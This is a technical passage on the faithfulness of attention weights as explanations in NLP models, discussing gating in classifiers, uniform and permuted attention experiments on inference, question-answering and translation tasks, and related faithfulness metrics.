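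$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t s_t - \alpha_t^{\varnothing} s_t^{\varnothing}\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the polarity score, and the symbols marked $\varnothing$ are the weight and polarity score at that position in a text made only of placeholders. As in the model's output, the weight appears only multiplied by the polarity score.

A small weight is easier to interpret than a large one. With the hidden states fixed, deleting position $t$ and rescaling the other weights changes the output score by at most $\alpha_t$ times the span of the polarity scores. A small weight therefore rules out a large effect from deleting that hidden state, unless the span is very large, whereas a large weight shows only that the hidden state could have had an effect. This bound doesn't cover substituting a different word, which could increase the weight.

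Gate weights also have no sign, so they cannot show whether a word counts for or against a label. In one sentiment example from the same paper, attention and all the other methods tested highlighted "questionable", but only LIME and one gradient method marked its contribution as negative. Attention ranked "popular" highest, unlike the other methods. Because the query is constant, a classifier with several labels uses the same attention weights for all of them, so its heatmap cannot show why the model chose one label over another.

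Some newer language models have gates that are separate from the attention weights. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 30 variants in models of up to 15 billion parameters and finds the largest gains from a sigmoid gate placed after softmax attention. A heatmap of the softmax weights in such a model doesn't show how the gate then changes the attention output.

### What the annotators saw

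Vashishth and colleagues also ran their IMDb human evaluation on bAbI, a set of toy stories with questions. Annotators again judged the three most heavily weighted words, in a mix of 100 samples with the original weights and 100 with permuted ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84 on IMDb and 0.82 on bAbI.

| Samples | Correct, words relevant | Correct, not relevant | Wrong, words relevant | Wrong, not relevant | Total correct |
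|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, original | 79.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 91 |
| IMDb, permuted | 9.5 | 74.5 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 84 |
| bAbI, original | 97 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 98 |
| bAbI, permuted | 9.5 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 63.5 | 24 |

The numbers are percentages, and each row adds up to 100. The half points presumably come from averaging two annotators' judgments, since the totals for correctness, which needed no annotator, are all whole numbers.

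With permuted attention weights, the IMDb model made 7 fewer correct predictions per 100 samples and the bAbI model made 74 fewer. After shuffling, the bAbI model was right in 43% of the samples where the highest weights happened to fall on relevant words and in 19% of the others. The IMDb model was right in 79% and 85%, respectively. These percentages are rough because the highest weights fell on relevant words in only about 22 bAbI samples and 12 IMDb samples. Still, they suggest that the bAbI model lost accuracy partly because weight had moved away from the useful words, and not only because the shuffled weights differed from those it was trained with.

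All this evidence about the model comes from the permutation, since the annotators' judgements measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. On IMDb, for example, annotators mostly approved of the original weights, although the model barely depended on where those weights lay. The 98.5% approval on bAbI would be equally weak evidence of faithfulness without the collapse after permutation.

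Vashishth and colleagues also point to a review that reads "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." The largest weights fall on "great", "too" and "bad", and the researchers take this attention to words of both sentiments as a sign of gating. That seems right, but gating does not make the weights unfaithful. If "great" raises the score and "bad" lowers it, both words influenced the output, and faithful unsigned weights should highlight both.

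### Polarity scores and attention scores

Sun and Lu study these two roles separately. Their basic classifier has no encoder, so every word $w$ has one vector $x_w$ wherever it occurs. Two numbers then describe the word across the whole dataset:

$$s_w = \theta^\top x_w, \qquad a_w = \frac{q^\top x_w}{\lambda}$$

The polarity score $s_w$ is the same quantity as before, but for a word instead of a position. The attention score $a_w$ determines how much weight the word tends to get, and $\lambda$ is a scaling constant chosen before training. Unlike an attention weight, neither score depends on the other words in the text.

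They ask what training does to the two scores of positive words (found mostly in positive texts), negative words and neutral words. For the attention score, the rate of change over $m$ training texts is

$$\frac{da_w}{d\tau} = \frac{q^\top\theta}{m\lambda}\,\pi(w) + \frac{\lVert q\rVert^2}{m\lambda^2}\,\rho(w) + F$$

with

$$\pi(w) = \sum y\,\beta\,\alpha, \qquad \rho(w) = \sum y\,\beta\,\alpha\,(s_w - S)$$

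The sums run over all occurrences of the word. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $\alpha$ is the word's attention weight at each occurrence, $S$ is the score of the whole text, and $\beta$ is the probability the model still assigns to the wrong label.

$\pi(w)$ is positive for positive words, negative for negative words and near zero for neutral ones, so its term pushes the attention scores of positive and negative words in opposite directions. But $\rho(w)$ is positive for both kinds, because each favours the correct label more strongly than the average text around it. Its term raises the attention scores of all label-bearing words above those of neutral words, as a reader of heatmaps would want. The remainder $F$ works in the same direction or has little effect.

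The dominant term depends on $\lambda$ and the angle between $q$ and $\theta$. The first term shrinks as $1/\lambda$ and the second as $1/\lambda^2$, so a large $\lambda$ favours the first. If $q$ and $\theta$ are perpendicular, the first term vanishes. A very small $\lambda$ disturbs the training of the polarity scores.

Results from experiments with 100-dimensional word vectors mostly matched the analysis. At $\lambda = 10$, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral ones on SST, IMDb and 20 Newsgroups. But at $\lambda = 100$ on SST, positive words scored below both neutral and negative words. Sun and Lu counted a word as positive only if it occurred more than three times as often in positive texts as in negative ones, so the plots leave out words with intermediate associations.

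Test accuracy gives almost no warning of the change.

| $\lambda$ | SST, no encoder | SST, LSTM | IMDb, no encoder | IMDb, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 87.7 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 89.2 | 87.8 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 89.3 | 88.4 |

When $\lambda$ is large, the attention scores are so close together that the model nearly takes a plain average, and its prediction depends mostly on the polarity scores. In the SST model with $\lambda = 100$, the attention scores lie roughly between −0.05 and 0.10, so the largest weight in a text is only about 1.16 times the smallest. A heatmap that stretches its colours over this range would show strong contrast between words that the model weights almost equally. Sun and Lu restored sensible attention scores by penalising the overlap between $q$ and $\theta$ during training, but this did not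 significantly improve accuracy, so ordinary training does little to favour readable weights.

In Wu and colleagues' one-layer model, a single training step moves each word's vector along $\theta$ in proportion to how much more often the word occurs with one label than with the other, but hardly changes the vectors' alignment with the query. This order fits Sun and Lu's formula, where $\rho(w)$ can favour informative words only after they have acquired polarity scores. Sun and Lu's unwanted term vanishes when the query is perpendicular to $\theta$, and Wu and colleagues expect the trained query to be nearly perpendicular when all decisive words are equally tied to their labels.

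Both analyses describe how often words occur with each label, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not cover interactions between words. Without an encoder, "good" has the same two scores in "a good film" and "not a good film". With an LSTM, the scores belong to hidden states, which can also carry information from other words. In the first row of the table, where $\lambda = 0.001$, softmax puts nearly all the weight on one position. The model without an encoder then does little better than guessing on IMDb, but the LSTM model still reaches 87.7%, probably because a single hidden state can summarise much of the review. A heatmap of the LSTM model's attention would highlight one word, even though the evidence came from many.

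## Inference and question answering: when the second text enters through attention

The gate argument does not apply to tasks with two input texts, because the attention score there depends on both. Replacing the learned weights in models for these tasks lowers accuracy by tens of points, compared with a point or two for most text classifiers. Much of that difference comes from the models' architecture, in which the second text can influence the answer only through the attention weights. Replacing the learned weights therefore also removes the second text's influence.

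### One route from the second text to the answer

Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, pair the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with three hypotheses. The correct label is contradiction for the hypothesis that the kid is taking a nap there, neutral for the hypothesis that she is having fun there with her family, and entailment for the hypothesis that she is having fun there.

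The model that Jain and Wallace and Vashishth and colleagues tested encodes the two texts separately. The premise encoder produces a vector $h^x_t$ for each of the premise's $T$ words. The last hidden state of the hypothesis encoder, $h^y$, summarises the hypothesis and serves as the query in the additive score:

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h^x_t + W_2 h^y)$$

After softmax, the classifier receives the weighted average of the premise vectors:

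$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h^x_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(\theta c)$$

The hypothesis summary $h^y$ appears only in the score. The premise encoder does not take the hypothesis as input, so the premise vectors contain nothing from it. The classifier receives only $c$.

Question answering works the same way, with a passage in place of the premise and a question in place of the hypothesis. On the CNN dataset, the passage is a news article in which codes replace the names, and the answer is one of those codes. On bAbI, the passage is a simple artificial story and the answer is a word such as "garden". Its three tasks require the model to use one, two and three facts, respectively.

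### Accuracy without learned weights

In 2019, Vashishth and colleagues replaced the learned attention weights in these models in the same ways as in their text classifiers. The table shows the resulting accuracy in per cent, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform in training and use | Uniform in use only | Permuted in use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
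| SNLI (inference) | 75.7 | 33.9 (−41.8) | 32.8 (−42.9) | 34.7 (−41.0) |
| MultiNLI (inference) | 61.1 | 34.5 (−26.6) | 32.4 (−28.7) | 33.5 (−27.6) |
| CNN | 63.4 | 32.6 (−30.8) | 7.5 (−55.9) | 8.6 (−54.8) |
| bAbI, one fact | 96.1 | 51.7 (−44.4) | 32.7 (−63.4) | 28.3 (−67.8) |
| bAbI, two facts | 95.8 | 48.4 (−47.4) | 35.4 (−60.4) | 27.5 (−68.3) |
| bAbI, three facts | 92.8 | 44.4 (−48.4) | 30.7 (−62.1) | 26.1 (−66.7) |

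Models trained with uniform weights lost about half their accuracy on average, which Vashishth and colleagues took as support for their claim that attention in these tasks is more than a gate. Random weights gave results within 1.5 points of the uniform ones.

The bAbI rows need some caution because the size of the loss on the two-fact and three-fact tasks depends on the set-up. With learned attention, Jain and Wallace's model reached only 48% and 62% on these tasks, and Mohankumar and colleagues' similar model reached 40% and 48%. Vashishth and colleagues' model does about as well as some of these with uniform weights. They describe the supporting statements as the context for each question, so they may have given their model shorter stories.

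### Why inference falls to chance

SNLI and MultiNLI have three labels, and with uniform weights the accuracy on both is close to one third. The equations explain why. If every weight is $1/T$, then

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h^x_t$$

and $h^y$ has disappeared. The classifier must give the same answer to all three hypotheses about the kid in the garden, and can be right about only one of them. SNLI consists largely of such sets, because its annotators wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise. The premise alone therefore says almost nothing about the label, and no amount of training can make up for the missing hypothesis.

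The numbers fit this closely. By Jain and Wallace's counts, the SNLI test set has 3,219, 3,237 and 3,368 examples of the three labels, so a model that always gives the same answer scores between 32.8% and 34.3%. The model with uniform weights in both training and use scores 33.9%, which is within that range. With uniform weights only in use, the score is 32.8%, at the lower end of the range.

This is a deduction from published equations, and an implementation could pass the hypothesis to the classifier in a way the equations omit. The inference scores make that unlikely. SNLI hypotheses partly predict the label by themselves, because certain words are much more common under one label than another, so a classifier that also received the hypothesis directly should stay well above one third.

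Vashishth and colleagues' second model, a variant designed by Tim Rocktäschel and colleagues, starts its hypothesis encoder from the final state of the premise encoder, so $h^y$ summarises both texts. The premise vectors are still independent of the hypothesis, and uniform weights again reduce accuracy sharply, from 78.1% to 33.9% on SNLI and from 62.4% to 34.9% on MultiNLI. A classifier with direct access to $h^y$ would be unlikely to do so badly.

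Permutation moves the attention weights to other positions but keeps their sizes, which still depend on the hypothesis. The classifier might in principle get some information about the hypothesis from whether the weights are peaked or flat. This information seems to be of little use to a model not trained to use it, since the permuted models score 34.7% and 36.4% on SNLI.

The loss on SNLI therefore combines two effects. Uniform weights stop the model from selecting among the premise words, and they also remove its access to the hypothesis. Losing the hypothesis is enough on its own to reduce accuracy to a third, so the experiment cannot measure how much selecting the right premise words matters. In a sentiment classifier, uniform weights remove only the selection, and the model still receives the whole text. The 0.8-point loss on IMDb and the 41.8-point loss on SNLI thus come from different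 interventions, although both are called uniform attention.

### What a passage gives away without the question

Uniform weights also keep information about the question from reaching a question-answering model, but the passage alone still helps because it contains the answer. CNN has 584 possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 0.2% of the time. The model trained with uniform weights reaches 32.6%, presumably by choosing names that are prominent in the article. In a bAbI story where two people go to two different places, a model without the question has a 50% chance of picking the right place, and the model trained with uniform weights scores 51.7% on the one-fact task.

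This also explains how much a model recovers (the difference between the table's two columns for uniform weights) when it is trained with uniform weights from the start.

| Dataset | Recovered by training (points) |
|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.1 |
| MultiNLI | 2.1 |
| CNN | 25.1 |
| bAbI, one / two / three facts | 19.0 / 13.0 / 13.7 |

On the inference tasks, the model has nothing to learn from the premise alone, so both versions end up at chance. On CNN, training with learned attention does not push a model to store the article's prominent names in a form that survives averaging. The model is trained on vectors that point to one answer, and an average over several hundred words is quite different. A model trained on plain averages can adapt to them, so its loss of 30.8 points is what remains after it has learned to guess well without the question. The 55.9-point loss of the model trained with learned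 attention also includes the effect of unfamiliar input.

Permuting attention weights hurts performance more than making them uniform on bAbI, but slightly less on CNN. In bAbI's short stories, a uniform average still includes a fair amount of the answer word's vector, whereas permutation usually moves most of the weight to another word. In CNN's news articles, a uniform average includes very little of that vector, so uniform weights lose this advantage.

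### What the weights mean when they carry the hypothesis

Letting the hypothesis enter only through attention also affects how to read a heatmap. If the premise stays the same, so do its vectors, and the model can change its answer only by changing the weights. To answer "contradiction" to one hypothesis and "entailment" to another, it needs at least one premise vector that favours contradiction over entailment and at least one that favours the reverse.

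An invented example with three premise words shows what this could look like. The numbers are each word's polarity scores for the three labels.

| Premise word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| kid | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| playing | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| garden | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If the attention weights for the hypothesis about the nap are 0.8 on "playing" and 0.1 on each of the others, the label scores are 0.3, 0.3 and 2.4, and the model predicts contradiction with a probability of 0.80. If the weight on "kid" is 0.8 for the hypothesis about having fun, the model predicts entailment with the same probability. Uniform weights give each label a score of 1 and a probability of one third for any hypothesis.

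In this model, the weights strongly affect the output and correctly identify the hidden state that decided it, but they could still mislead a reader. The heavy weight on "kid" transmits the label, although the word "kid" is not evidence that the child is having fun. The heatmap also omits the words of the hypothesis, which determined where the weight went. Trained models may not divide the labels among words so neatly, but the equations allow it, and measuring accuracy under uniform weights cannot rule it out.

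The requirement also explains why inference models differ from film-review classifiers. A sentiment classifier can work well even when it gives every position a similar polarity score, in which case changing the attention weights has little effect on the output. If an inference model uses the hypothesis only to set the attention weights, similar scores at every position would prevent the hypothesis from affecting the answer, so training has to make the scores differ.

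Conicity, the overall similarity of the hidden states, is again a poor predictor of how much attention weights matter to performance. Mohankumar and colleagues measured a conicity of 0.56 on SNLI, slightly higher than on Yelp, where replacing the attention weights with a plain average lowers performance by less than a point.

### When the second text has another route

A fairer test of selection would keep the second text available when the weights become uniform. Adding its summary to the classifier's input would be enough:

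$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(\theta c + \phi h^y)$$

where $\phi$ is another learned matrix. With uniform weights, this model still knows the hypothesis and has an unselective summary of the premise, so any loss comes from the missing selection.

In the two-input models of Mohankumar and colleagues, which cover SNLI, CNN, bAbI and question pairs from Quora, the classifier also receives only the weighted average of one text, with the other text as the query. Because the query text has the same single route to the classifier, these models don't provide such a control and would presumably fail in the same way.

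Stronger inference models of the period had a route for the second text besides attention. Ghaeini and colleagues studied ESIM, which they describe as the basis for many of the top systems. ESIM reads the two sentences separately, uses attention to align each word with the words of the other sentence, and then passes both sentences through another LSTM layer before comparing them. Jain and Wallace deliberately left out designs in which each text attends to the other, so their inference results are for simpler models than the best then available.

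ESIM correctly labelled all three hypotheses about the kid in the garden, although its three attention maps looked fairly similar. This could not happen in a single-route model, where the same premise with the same attention weights always gives the same answer. In ESIM, the attention map shows which words the model aligned, and later layers use that alignment to compute the label.

To find out which alignments affected the decision, Ghaeini and colleagues computed what they call attention saliency. For a premise word $i$ and a hypothesis word $j$ with attention score $e_{ij}$, it is

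$$\left|\frac{\partial S(y)}{\partial e_{ij}}\right|$$

where $S(y)$ is the score of the predicted label. It measures how strongly that score responds to a tiny change in the attention score. The saliency maps differed clearly between the three hypotheses. For the contradiction, they emphasised the alignment of "is playing" with "taking a nap", and for the neutral case the alignment of "kid" with "her family".

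Another comparison held the texts fixed and changed the model. The premises were "John ordered a book from amazon" and the same sentence with "Mary", and the hypothesis was that a man ordered a book. A small ESIM with 50-dimensional vectors predicted "neutral" for both. A larger one with 300 dimensions correctly predicted entailment for John and contradiction for Mary. Their attention maps were again similar, but saliency concentrated on "ordered" in the small model and on the alignment of the names with "man" in the large one.

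These are a few chosen examples, and Ghaeini and colleagues did not remove or flatten the attention, so the results don't measure how much accuracy ESIM would lose without it. The examples do show that attention maps can stay almost the same while the decision changes, which makes the maps a poor explanation of that decision.

The single-layer model shows why saliency can differ where the weights do not. Let $S$ be the output score, or the difference between two label scores, and $s_t$ the corresponding polarity score of position $t$. Differentiating the weighted average gives

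$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t\,(s_t - S)$$

Saliency thus includes the second factor that a heatmap omits, which is how far the position's polarity score is from the average. But it understates the effect of deleting a position with a large weight. If $S'$ is the output score after deleting position $t$ and rescaling the other weights, saliency equals $(1-\alpha_t)(S - S')$. For a word with a weight of 0.95, that is a twentieth of the effect of deleting it. A question-answering model that puts nearly all its weight on the answer could therefore show low saliency where its output depends most on one vector.

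The CNN dataset allows a rougher comparison, using actual accuracies. A model without an attention layer can still process both the article and the question through the running state of an LSTM. Auvolat, Mesnard and Simon (2016), in *Question Answering with Deep Learning*, reimplemented the reading models that DeepMind had published the year before. Their code page, *DeepMind : Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, lists test accuracies for both their experiments and DeepMind's.

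| Reader | DeepMind | Reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| With attention | 63.0 | 61.07 |
| LSTM without attention | 57.0 | 47 |
| Two-layer bidirectional LSTM without attention | – | 61.62 |

Readers without attention scored 6 points lower in DeepMind's experiments and 14 points lower in the reimplementation, but a better recurrent reader without attention closed the gap. These readers differ in more than their attention, so the score differences don't isolate the effect of selection. They show that a model can answer CNN questions well without attention if the question reaches the output in some other way. The loss of 30.8 points under uniform weights reflects the model's design as much as the task.

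BERT, a pretrained transformer, takes the premise and hypothesis as a single sequence and can mix them in every layer, so holding attention constant in such a model is again a different test.

### Moving the weights in a trained model

Shuffling or zeroing the weights in a trained model tests more directly what its output depends on. Jain and Wallace concluded from their shuffling experiments that large changes in output were the exception, and they singled out the diabetes records as one. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that the CNN results were another, because it was hard to permute the weights randomly without changing the model's scores. Vashishth and colleagues repeated the test on a wider range of tasks. In single-sequence tasks, the median change in output was small even when the largest weight was between 0.75 and 1, but in pair-sequence tasks it was considerably larger.

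Jain and Wallace nevertheless found adversarial weights for many question-answering examples. They allowed the output to change by a total variation distance of up to 0.05, compared with 0.01 in text classification, because question answering has more possible outputs. In the examples they print, the output changes by far less than that limit.

In one example, the question asks which federal education minister visited a shop and saw cameras. The learned weights highlight the minister's code where the article describes her visit, and the adversarial weights highlight the same code where she "levied her accusation". The output changes by 0.005. In the toy story where John and Sandra both travel to the garden, adversarial weights change the output for "Where is Sandra?" by only 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that these adversarial weights pick another occurrence of the correct word. This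 is unsurprising, since the hidden state at either occurrence will strongly reflect that word.

Their observation also explains why random shuffling can be so harmful on CNN even though a search finds harmless alternatives. Suppose an article of 761 words, the average length, names the answer twice, and almost all the weight is on one of those two positions. A random shuffle has about one chance in 380 of putting the heavy weight on either of them, so nearly all of the 100 shuffles will disrupt the answer. A search that can inspect the output will easily find the other occurrence.

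Whether such an alternative undermines the heatmap depends on what a reader takes the heatmap to explain. The two versions agree on which word supplied the answer but conflict on which sentence justified it, because one of the two mentions of "garden" is about John's journey. The model would give the same answer about Sandra from either mention, so the output alone does not confirm that it relied on the right sentence.

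The inference example is harder to explain by a repeated word. The premise describes a man standing outside an ice cream shop and holding his bike, and the hypothesis is that a man is running on foot. Jain and Wallace found different weights over the premise that changed the output by 0.002. The hypothesis affects the classifier only through the weights, but many sets of weights can produce the same output. With three labels, the output depends on only two differences between scores, while the weights can vary over more than forty words and punctuation marks in this premise.

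Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that no trained attention layer had produced such weights also applies here. But they left question answering to future work, so their experiments with whole models trained to attend differently do not establish how far the weights could vary on these tasks.

Zeroing only the largest attention weight at least partly preserves the question's influence, because the question still determines how the model distributes the remaining weight. Vashishth and colleagues zeroed either the largest weight or a random one. In pair-sequence tasks, zeroing the largest had a substantially larger effect on the output when the two weights were far apart, while in single-sequence tasks even a considerable gap between them often made little difference to the output.

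Mohankumar and colleagues removed hidden states in order of attention until the answer changed. In question answering, the ordinary LSTM model's answer changed after few removals. They found that the model tends to attend to the answer word in the passage and cannot produce the answer without that word's hidden state. This is good evidence that the weights identify the hidden state from which the model reads its answer, which is the lowest standard of faithfulness that Serrano and Smith proposed. It does not show how the model found that state. In the story about Sandra, the encoder must have linked her name to "garden" before the model could use the question to pick out the right place, and the attention weights do not reflect that step.

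The model for detecting whether two Quora questions are paraphrases has the same design but gave a different result. Its decision flipped only after many removals, which Mohankumar and colleagues attribute to the need to consider the entire sentence. Punctuation made up 11.6% of the tokens but received 23.0% of the attention. A question mark cannot settle whether two questions mean the same thing, so the hidden states at punctuation marks probably hold information from the rest of the sentence. Using a second text as the query is evidently not enough to make a heatmap readable. Question answering also has the advantage that its answer is usually a word in the passage, with its own hidden state.

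Later experiments with the same architecture also separate whether a task needs attention from how accurately attention ranks the words. *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kitada and Iyatomi, 2022) compares ordinary training with several other methods. One of these, from the same researchers' earlier work, repeatedly shifts the attention scores in the direction that most increases the error and trains the model to answer correctly anyway. With this method, accuracy on CNN rose from 56.25% to 62.08%, and the score on SNLI (micro-F1, here equivalent to accuracy) rose from 73.52% to 77.21%. These gains are larger in percentage points than those on film reviews and news topics, but they close only 13% and 14% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 11 to 18% on the three single-text datasets. By this measure, the tasks that need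 attention did not benefit especially from training it to be robust.

In the ordinarily trained models, attention also correlated less with gradient-based word importance on the pair-sequence tasks (0.52 to 0.74) than on the single-sequence tasks (0.79 to 0.85). Gradients are an imperfect measure of importance, particularly with a recurrent encoder, but attention does not agree with them best on the datasets where uniform attention lowers performance most.

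## Translation: attention chosen anew for every output word

When Vashishth and colleagues made the attention weights uniform in inference models, they removed the hypothesis's influence as well as the model's ability to select premise words. Translation tests selection more cleanly. The query is the decoder's current state, which also reaches the output directly, and a plain average of the source vectors still carries the whole source sentence. Uniform weights therefore remove only the ability to favour different source words at different steps, yet translation quality still falls steeply.

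### One average for a whole sentence

At step $t$, a recurrent decoder updates its state $d_t$ using the word it has just output. It then predicts the next word from that state and the weighted average $c_t$ of the source sentence's hidden states together:

$$c_t = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_{t,i} h_i, \qquad p(y_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(g(d_t, c_t)\bigr)$$

With uniform weights, $c_t$ equals the plain average $\bar h$ at every step, so the decoder receives the same source vector for every output word. Only the decoder's own state can indicate which part of the sentence to translate next.

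Vashishth and colleagues measured the loss in translation quality in 2019 on two English-German datasets. Multi30k contains image captions, and News Commentary contains sentences from opinion journalism. The scores are BLEU, with the change in brackets.

| Dataset | Scoring formula | Learned weights | Uniform in training and use | Uniform in use only | Permuted in use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
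| Multi30k | additive | 31.3 | 20.9 (−10.4) | 1.9 (−29.4) | 1.6 (−29.7) |
| Multi30k | dot product | 31.5 | 20.9 (−10.6) | 1.8 (−29.7) | 1.4 (−30.1) |
| News Commentary | additive | 12.6 | 3.9 (−8.7) | 0.8 (−11.8) | 0.5 (−12.1) |
| News Commentary | dot product | 12.7 | 3.9 (−8.8) | 0.7 (−12.0) | 0.5 (−12.2) |

Models trained with uniform attention weights lose about half their score on average, close to the relative loss on pair-sequence tasks. If the weights are made uniform only after training, the score falls almost to zero. As in the classifiers, part of that drop occurs because the model receives averages unlike those it saw in training. In translation, errors also accumulate, because the decoder uses each wrong word to predict the next one.

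The Multi30k model trained with uniform weights keeps two thirds of its score, while the News Commentary model keeps less than a third. Sentence length is the obvious explanation. Captions typically have around a dozen words and news sentences about twice as many, so each source word makes up roughly 8% of the average for a caption and 4% for a news sentence. Bahdanau and colleagues had found that a decoder working from a single fixed summary of the source does worse as sentences get longer.

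The rest of the table gives little support to the explanation based on length. In text classification, length mattered most when uniform weights replaced learned ones after training, since long reviews then lost far more accuracy than short texts. In translation, both datasets lose about 94% of their score under that change. They differ only when the model can adapt to uniform weights, which recovers 19.0 BLEU points on Multi30k and 3.1 on News Commentary. The scores before this recovery are so near zero that they could hide a real difference, so the comparison doesn't rule length out. But the results fit at least as well with the fact that Multi30k's captions are formulaic. A decoder that has learned how captions usually go can rebuild much of one from an evenly weighted summary of the source. Captions are shorter and more predictable than news, and Vashishth and colleagues do not report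 BLEU by sentence length. Grouping the sentences of a single dataset by length would help separate the two explanations.

### Changing the weights for one word at a time

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) altered the attention weights for one output word at a time and left everything before it unchanged, so that errors would not accumulate. Their German-English model used two-layer LSTMs. For each of 139,465 output tokens, they checked whether the model's top choice stayed the same. They counted function words separately from content words. Function words, such as "the" and "is", have little meaning of their own. In this study they also included punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker, and they made up 68% of the output.

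| Change to the weights | Function words preserved | Content words preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with the peak moved | 33% | 6% |
| Uniform | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three above | 68% | 21% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Only the last hidden state | 20% | 2% |
| Only the most attended position | 71% | 83% |
| Largest weight kept, the rest made uniform | 86% | 86% |

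By these figures, uniform weights leave about 40% of all output words unchanged. This is consistent with the near-zero BLEU scores because BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words. If each word independently had a 0.4 probability of staying the same, a run of four would stay the same less than 3% of the time, even without any effect from earlier mistakes.

Moradi and colleagues concluded that attention weights cannot reliably explain a translation model's choices. In one of their examples, the model output "accessible" while attending mainly to its German equivalent, "verfügbar". It still output "accessible" when they gave "verfügbar" no weight and moved the largest weight to "alle" ("everyone"). They tried only three alternative sets of weights per word, so 68% and 21% are lower bounds on how often a set exists that leaves the output unchanged.

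For content words, though, the same table is fairly good evidence that attention is faithful. Removing the most attended hidden state changes 85% of them, and keeping only that state preserves 83%, so the top position is usually both necessary and sufficient. Nearly half of function words change when the top position is removed, but only 71% stay the same when only that position is kept. Giving the other positions equal shares of the remaining weight raises this to 86%. Function words seem to depend more on the source sentence as a whole than on any particular word in it.

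When the attention weights were zeroed, the only function words that survived were commas. The 8,582 commas in the output make up 9% of all function words, so nearly every comma survived. Moradi and colleagues took this to mean that the decoder is very good at predicting commas without attention, but a model that produced a comma at every step would give the same figures.

Such a breakdown is plausible because zeroing removes something that no ordinary set of weights can remove. As long as the weights sum to 1,

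$$c_t = \bar h + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_{t,i}\,(h_i - \bar h)$$

so the decoder always receives $\bar h$ in full, and the weights control only the departure from it. Uniform weights cancel the departure. Setting all the weights to zero cancels $\bar h$ as well, and the decoder has never worked without it. The drop from 53% to 9% therefore mixes the value of a rough summary of the source with the shock of an impossible input, and the 9% is no estimate of how many words the decoder could produce by itself.

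### The decoder's own language model

Like a language model, a decoder learns which words tend to follow which in the target language, so it can predict an output word with little information from the source. Text classifiers have no such alternative to attention.

If the output layer were linear, the score of a candidate word $w$ would be

$$S_t(w) = \theta_w^\top c_t + \varphi_w^\top d_t$$

with one term for the source and one for the decoder's state, which reflects the words output so far (the target prefix). As in a text classifier, no choice of weights can push the source term beyond its most extreme position. Suppose that after "of", the prefix puts "course" 6 points ahead of every other word, and that no source position favours another word over "course" by more than 4. The model will then output "course" under any attention weights at all. Real output layers are not linear, but the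 competition between the two terms is similar.

In Moradi and colleagues' tests, the content words that most often survived changes to the attention weights fit this account. At least one set of altered weights preserved "course" in 87% of cases and "bit" in 88%, and both words usually complete a stock phrase. "States" survived more often than "united" (73% against 62%), as expected if the first word helps predict the second, although each occurred only 20 to 30 times. Among function words, the "'t" of "don't" and "can't" survived in 96% of cases. The end-of-sentence marker survived in 94%, so a model's attention weights are little help in explaining why it stopped translating too early.

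Two years later the same researchers turned these tests into a score. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, define the faithfulness of a model's attention as

$$F = \frac{\text{output words that change under all three tests}}{\text{all output words}}$$

where the tests are the removal of the largest weight, uniform weights and random permutation. For an ordinarily trained model, content words scored 78% in Czech-English and 76% in German-English, and function words 33% and 32%. These are nearly the complements of the 21% and 68% from 2019, since the score counts the words that no alternative preserved.

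The score mainly measures whether a word depends on the weights. Only removing the largest weight directly tests their ranking, and that test lacks Serrano and Smith's comparison with a random position. The score does capture the difference between word types well, which means that a heatmap's row for a noun can deserve trust even when its row for a comma deserves very little.

A penalty on spread-out attention lowered the German-English model's normalised entropy from 0.29 to 0.14, where 0 means all the weight is on one word and 1 means the weights are uniform. The model's scores stayed at 76% and 33%, so sharper weights did not close the gap. Training the model directly to pass the tests did raise the scores.

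Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much the source and the target prefix each contribute to a prediction, without using attention weights. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the predicted word's score backwards through the layers while keeping the total constant, so the two shares add up to 1. In English-French transformers, the source's share declined as the translation grew and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker, in line with the 94% above. When they replaced the prefix with an unrelated sentence, the source's share fell at every position, even when the prefix was only one token long. The trends are more reliable than the exact shares, which depend on a setting that Voita and colleagues chose partly because the alternative gave heatmaps that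 looked unreasonable.

Moradi and colleagues expect attention to become less faithful in larger models, whose decoders are better at guessing the next word. Voita and colleagues found that models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, relied on the source more than a model trained on one million. This trend runs in the opposite direction, but it concerns the amount of training data, and neither paper tests model size.

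### Alignment is a separate question

Many people judge translation heatmaps by whether each output word attends to the source word it translates. Human annotators can mark these word alignments, and researchers compare them with the most attended positions by means of the alignment error rate:

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

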